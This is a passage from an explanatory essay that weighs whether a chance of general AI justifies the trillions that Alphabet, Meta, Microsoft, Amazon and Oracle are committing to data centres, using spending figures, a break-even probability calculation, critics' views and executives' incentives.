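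So far the evidence fits some economists' predictions of small or slow effects better than it fits GATE. It also counts somewhat against the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, which starts with income per person growing at 4.2% a year. Total output in US businesses outside farming grew by only 2.6% in the latest year. The evidence doesn't show that Acemoglu is right, because an effect of less than 0.1 percentage points a year would be too small to see in such data. One revision to a single quarter's productivity growth, from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, was more than ten times as large.

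The figures may also understate what AI has done. Ruan cites the productivity J-curve, an idea developed by Erik Brynjolfsson and others. When a major technology arrives, companies spend years retraining staff and reorganising, and the statistics record the costs well before the benefits.

Slow growth now is also weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti ran their slower simulation with three endings, and the three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth falls to about 0.5% a year. In the third, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

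## How does the claim enter investment forecasts?

Economists can forecast several possible futures, but companies have to decide now how many data centres to build. A data centre that barely pays for itself while AI is a useful tool could be hugely profitable if AI learns to do most office work. Even a small chance of strong AI can therefore justify heavy spending, if the profits would be large enough and would go to the companies that paid for the data centres.

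### How much are companies spending?

By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to the Bloomberg count in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for future leases, some of which last 30 years. The other $1.9 trillion is for purchases such as equipment and energy.

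The total is only a rough measure of spending on AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) that the total includes consumer devices at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but leaves out existing leases and debts.

Plans for a single year are easier to interpret. The table uses the 2026 plans in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) and the 2025 total in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*.

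| Company | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft, 2026 | About $170 billion |
| Meta, 2026 | Up to $145 billion |
| All four, 2026 | Up to $740 billion |
| All four, 2025 | $410 billion |

That is an increase of about 80%. It may be larger, because the company figures for 2025 in The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* add up to only $360 billion. SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more.

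In the third quarter of 2026, all of these companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Forecasters expect spending to keep rising. The bank Goldman Sachs expects annual AI-related capital spending to reach $1.6 trillion by 2031 (Wang and Chen, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, 2026). The accounting firm PwC projects that total spending on data centres could exceed $30 trillion by 2050 (Gulf Times, *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections*, 2026).

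### Who justifies the spending by general AI?

Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has made some of the largest claims. In a 2024 letter to shareholders, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, he predicted that artificial superintelligence would be "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans" and arrive in about ten years.

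But the letter makes a much smaller claim about general AI, which Son expects only to match a human genius. He thinks it won't dramatically change our way of life as long as it stays within human limits. He expects superintelligence to come later, when many general systems push one another to improve. His factor of 10,000 is therefore a version of the self-improvement claim and, like Loosemore and Goertzel's figures, compares machines with people rather than with narrow AI.

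The multiple Son predicts has also changed a great deal. In 2017 he expected computers to have 1,000 times the average person's IQ within 30 years (Pressman, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, 2017). The average IQ is 100, so that would be a score of 100,000. Such a score has no clear meaning, because IQ isn't on a ratio scale and the highest score among eight billion people would be about 195. By 2023 his multiple was ten, for the year 2030 (Fortune, 2023). In his 2026 letter, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, he says that AI will far surpass human intelligence but gives no multiple.

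In SoftBank's 2025 annual report, Son wrote that within ten years a small number of superintelligence companies would generate at least 5% of world output, or about ¥1,300 trillion, with profit margins of nearly 50%. At the report's exchange rate, that is about $9 trillion of output and up to $4.5 trillion of profit a year.

In July 2026, Masayoshi Son told a conference that AI-related industries would make up about 20% of world output in 2040 and would need almost $5 trillion of investment a year (Ono 2026, *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’*). He called the $5 trillion "a rounding error" next to AI's revenue, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*, but he didn't explain how he arrived at either figure.

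World output is now roughly $110 trillion. If it grows by 3% a year, it will reach about $166 trillion in 2040, and a 20% share for AI would be $33 trillion. A $5 trillion investment would then equal 15% of AI's revenue, which is affordable but substantial. If AI's share were 5%, the investment would equal 60%. Son's argument depends almost entirely on the share, and he gave no evidence for it.

Others in the industry also talk about AI beyond human level. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described the company's spending as a way to bring "personal superintelligence to billions of people". IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler AI Race* reports that the investor Gavin Baker has said the leaders of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet are racing to create a "Digital God". Baker also said that Larry Page, who co-founded Google,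 had told employees he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. That remark is second-hand, and it would explain Page's attitude better than Alphabet's budget.

Some of the largest spenders instead give reasons that don't require general AI, mainly customer demand. In a statement quoted by Quartz, Amazon's head, Andy Jassy, justified a plan to spend $200 billion by citing strong demand for existing services and opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company had been short of computing power for many quarters and needed to spend because demand was still increasing, according to *Big Tech Is Spending More Than Ever on AI* (2025).

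### How likely would general AI have to be?

A simple calculation shows how a small chance of general AI could justify the spending. Its assumptions are illustrative, though the assumed wage bill is close to the $50 trillion a year that people earn worldwide.

1. Companies spend $3 trillion and need a return of 10% a year, so they have to earn a profit of $300 billion a year.
2. AI sellers keep 20% of the value of the work that AI replaces. Their customers keep the rest as savings.
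3. Narrow AI replaces 2% of the world's work, worth $1 trillion in wages, so the sellers earn $200 billion.
4. General AI replaces half of the world's work, worth $25 trillion, so the sellers earn $5 trillion.

Narrow AI alone falls $100 billion short. The chance of general AI that would make up the difference on average is:

chance needed = (required profit − profit from narrow AI) / (profit from general AI − profit from narrow AI)

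This gives (300 − 200) / (5,000 − 200), or about 2%. The result depends heavily on the share of the value that sellers keep.

| Sellers' share | Profit from narrow AI | Profit from general AI | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 billion | $5 trillion | 2% |
| 10% | $100 billion | $2.5 trillion | 8% |
| 5% | $50 billion | $1.25 trillion | 21% |
| 2% | $20 billion | $500 billion | 58% |
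| 1% | $10 billion | $250 billion | Not even certainty is enough |

If sellers keep a 20% share, the investment is reasonable even if general AI is unlikely, but if competition cuts that share to 2%, it is reasonable only if general AI is more likely than not. Investors who agree about the technology could therefore disagree about whether to invest because they expect different amounts of competition.

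The calculation doesn't include intelligence. General AI earns 25 times as much as narrow AI because it replaces 25 times as much work. A machine 10,000 times as intelligent as people would be worth no more to these investors unless it did more work, or more valuable work. So the investment case relies on the coverage and output claims, and it can hold even if general AI is no better than a specialist at any task.

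The sum also depends on how much the alternatives to general AI can do. If narrow systems, or today's general models, could replace 3% of the world's work, they would earn the full $300 billion and the investment wouldn't depend on general AI.

### What the sum leaves out

The $300 billion has to be profit, after the sellers have paid for electricity, staff and the other costs of running the systems. If those costs are half of their income, the effect is the same as cutting their share from 20% to 10%, and the chance needed rises to 8%.

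The calculation also treats all sellers of AI as one company, but the five companies behind the $3 trillion could build the data centres and then lose customers and profits to a rival. If AI replaced half of all work, wages might fall, and customers would then pay less to replace the rest. Bottlenecks could also limit the gains.

On the other hand, the calculation treats the $3 trillion as a single irreversible investment. Companies are tied to the leases they have signed, but they can delay ordering the next generation of chips. Being able to stop or expand later is valuable when the future is this uncertain.

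The largest omissions are probably when general AI arrives and how long the equipment lasts. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, has said that companies typically need to replace advanced AI chips within five years, according to Business Today's *‘$1.5 trillion bets’* (2025). If all $3 trillion went on chips that lasted five years, investors would need about $790 billion a year to recover the money and earn 10% on it. The chance of general AI needed to justify the investment would then rise from 2% to 12%, even if general AI arrived immediately. The true figure would be lower because buildings and power stations last much longer than chips.

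General AI may take far longer than five years. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047. If companies replace their chips every five years, they would be using the fourth set of replacements by either date, and today's chips would have worn out about two decades earlier.

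Profits are also worth less today the longer they take to arrive. An investor who requires a 10% annual return would pay only about 10 cents today for a dollar in 2050. If general AI couldn't arrive before 2050, the chance of it needed to justify the investment would rise from 2% to about 21%, even if the equipment lasted forever.

However, a median date of 2050 still allows a substantial chance of an earlier arrival. The institute's milestone is also more demanding than the one in the sum, because AI could replace half of the world's work without beating excellent professionals in every occupation. The long leases would still be running in 2050. The forecasts are a strong objection to buying today's chips solely because of general AI, but a weaker one to buying land and power connections for the same reason.

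### Critics of the bet

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the investor David Cahn argued that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments that companies were proposing for the next decade. He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which he said seemed focused on getting customers to use existing models.

Cahn was referring to plans for data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. Krishna estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion, so those plans would cost $8 trillion to $20 trillion. In the illustrative calculation, an $8 trillion outlay would need a 12.5% chance of general AI and a $20 trillion outlay a 37.5% chance, even if sellers kept 20%. Cahn's argument is therefore much stronger against the largest proposals than against the $3 trillion that companies have committed so far.

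He also imagined two estimates of the chance of general AI, one implied by the amount of spending and the other given by scientists. He thought the first was rising while the second was falling. But nobody can work out the first from the spending alone, because the same $3 trillion could require a chance of 2% or 58%, depending on competition. Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, make a related point about share prices. An analyst who values a company with a single growth rate hides the assumed probability of every AI milestone in that number, so two analysts who disagree can't find out why.

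Whether the spending looks like a bubble depends on the same hidden assumption. By one standard definition, an asset has a bubble component if its price exceeds the value of the profits investors can reasonably expect from it. In the first version of the sum, someone who gives general AI a 1% chance would value the $3 trillion investment at about $2.5 trillion and see a bubble, while someone who gives it a 5% chance would value the investment at $4.4 trillion and see a bargain.

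Krishna is more pessimistic than either. In December 2025 he put the chance that current technologies would achieve AGI at "zero to 1%", and he thought a breakthrough would probably require combining language models with some other form of knowledge. He calculated that an $8 trillion investment would need about $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest, the same 10% return as in the sum. At his odds, even the $3 trillion investment falls slightly short of that return. If sellers kept 25% of the value instead of 20%, a chance of just under 1% would be enough.

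Cahn and Krishna both wrote before the advances of 2026. Cahn's remark that progress had tapered off looks wrong after OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, and Krishna's odds now look too low. But better models don't guarantee higher profits, so Cahn's doubts about returns are still reasonable. Krishna also has a commercial interest in this dispute, because IBM sells AI tools to businesses and isn't among the biggest spenders on data centres.

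The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, considers it plausible that AI progress will slow or level off before 2030, for example because developers run short of data or energy. It also considers continued or faster progress plausible. Even a temporary stall would hurt investors, because the chips would keep ageing and the interest would still fall due.

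Borrowing makes an unlikely bet more dangerous. A shareholder might accept a 98% chance of disappointing profits for a 2% chance of enormous ones, but a lender wouldn't, because a lender gets the same interest however successful the borrower is. If a company owes $300 billion a year and narrow AI earns $200 billion, the investment may look fair on average, but the company can't pay its debts in the 98% of cases where general AI doesn't arrive.

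The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. It was concerned that trouble in one part of the system could spread more easily, though it didn't predict a crash.

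### How much can present demand pay for?

Companies already earn a lot from AI, and their sales are growing quickly. Microsoft's AI revenue reached an annual rate of $37 billion in spring 2026, up 123% in a year, as Ehsan reports. Google's cloud revenue rose by 63% to $20 billion in the first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026) reports in *科技巨头承诺2.4万亿投资AI数据中心* that Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 37% in the second quarter, and that Jassy said even $220 billion of capital spending wouldn't fully meet demand.

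Customers have also signed contracts for future years. S&P Global (2025) put Google Cloud's order backlog at $155 billion in late 2025, and the backlog had passed $460 billion by the following spring. Microsoft's backlog, which covers all its commercial products, rose from $392 billion to $627 billion over roughly the same period.

These figures are good evidence that much of the demand is real, but they overstate how much of it is independent of general AI. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of a backlog of about $2 trillion at the largest cloud companies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Both have customers, but they also rely on investors, some of whom expect general AI. If those investors lost confidence, OpenAI and Anthropic might be unable to pay for all the computing they have ordered.

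Chip sales are even weaker evidence. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia earned $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter. Much of that money came from the companies whose spending needs justifying, so it doesn't show that their own customers will eventually pay for the chips.

Revenue also has to grow a lot before it covers the investment. Microsoft's $37 billion in AI revenue is about a fifth of its planned capital spending for 2026. If that revenue kept growing by 123% a year, it would pass $180 billion in two years, more than this year's capital spending. But few businesses of that size keep up such growth for long, and revenue isn't profit. Microsoft's data centres also earn money from ordinary cloud services, so the gap is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests.

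Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They find strong support for the largest chip and cloud companies, but much less for speculative data-centre projects and AI start-ups with thin profits. Their conclusion seems fair. Present demand can probably support spending at the level of the past few years, but not the tens of trillions in the longest projections unless AI becomes able to do much more work.

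### Do cheap models hold prices down?

Competition matters as much to the calculation as the chance of general AI, and there are signs that it is strong. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record in November 2026, a congressional report found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own hardware. IEEE ComSoc also describes customers starting to economise on AI as they see what it costs.

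If prices keep falling at the rate Emberson and Roodman estimated, sellers of AI at a given level of performance will have to sell more than 12 times as much of it after a year to keep their revenue from falling.

Profits can hold up while prices fall, though. If better software lets the same chip answer ten times as many questions, a company can cut its price by 90% and earn as much per chip as before. Microsoft's AI revenue more than doubled while prices were falling, so customers must have bought far more AI, switched to more expensive models, or both. The Chinese models are also some months behind the best American ones, so sellers of the leading models may be able to charge a high price for new abilities until cheaper models catch up.

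The effect on old chips is similarly uncertain. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, argues that companies may have to abandon chips before they finish writing off the cost, because the cost of running models falls by a factor of 50 to 200 each year. Emberson and Roodman estimate a much slower fall, roughly twelvefold. Whichever figure is right, old chips lose value only to the extent that the savings come from new chips, since savings from better software make old chips more useful.

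It's unclear whether general AI would increase competition or end it. If several companies built it at about the same time, all could offer the same work, and customers would choose the cheapest. The sellers' share might then be closer to 2% than 20%. If self-improvement put one company far ahead, it could charge much more. Son's forecast of profit margins near 50% assumes something like the second case, with a few leaders taking most of the market.

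### Does the need to raise money shape what executives say?

Executives who predict general AI often have a lot to gain if investors believe them. By the end of 2026, SoftBank will have put more than $60 billion into OpenAI, partly with a $40 billion loan, according to The Next Web. The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son* reports that the bet on OpenAI has raised SoftBank's share price. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, wants the value of its holdings, minus its debts, to grow from ¥74 trillion to ¥1 quadrillion by 2042, which would require nearly 18% growth a year for 16 years. He says this depends on leading the way to superintelligence.

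This is evidence of a strong financial interest, but it doesn't show that the interest changed what Son says. He was predicting superhuman machines in 2017, years before SoftBank invested in OpenAI, although SoftBank also launched its Vision Fund for technology investments in 2017. He has also staked his own company on the prediction, which suggests that he believes it. His multiple has changed from 1,000 to 10 to 10,000, which is better evidence that the number isn't based on a measurement than that he is insincere.

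Talking about superintelligence doesn't always please investors. Meta's shares fell by more than 9% after it raised its spending plans and Zuckerberg said the money was for superintelligence. The higher spending alone may have caused the fall, but the promise of superintelligence didn't prevent it.

Some executives have said things that seem to work against their interest in raising money. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly urged the industry to slow down, and chip makers' shares fell, as Prior (2026) reports in *Wall Street Dismisses AI Slowdown Fears*. Warnings about a product's power may also advertise it. But if both optimism and warnings count as salesmanship, no statement by an executive could be evidence against the suspicion that executives are promoting their products.

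Executives also tend to give earlier dates than outside forecasters. Son expects superintelligence by about 2035, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for a much weaker milestone. The difference fits the idea that money affects predictions, but people who expect general AI soon are also more likely to start AI companies or invest in them, so they would be more optimistic than outsiders even if they never had to raise money. A better test would compare the same executives' predictions before, during and after their companies' fundraising.
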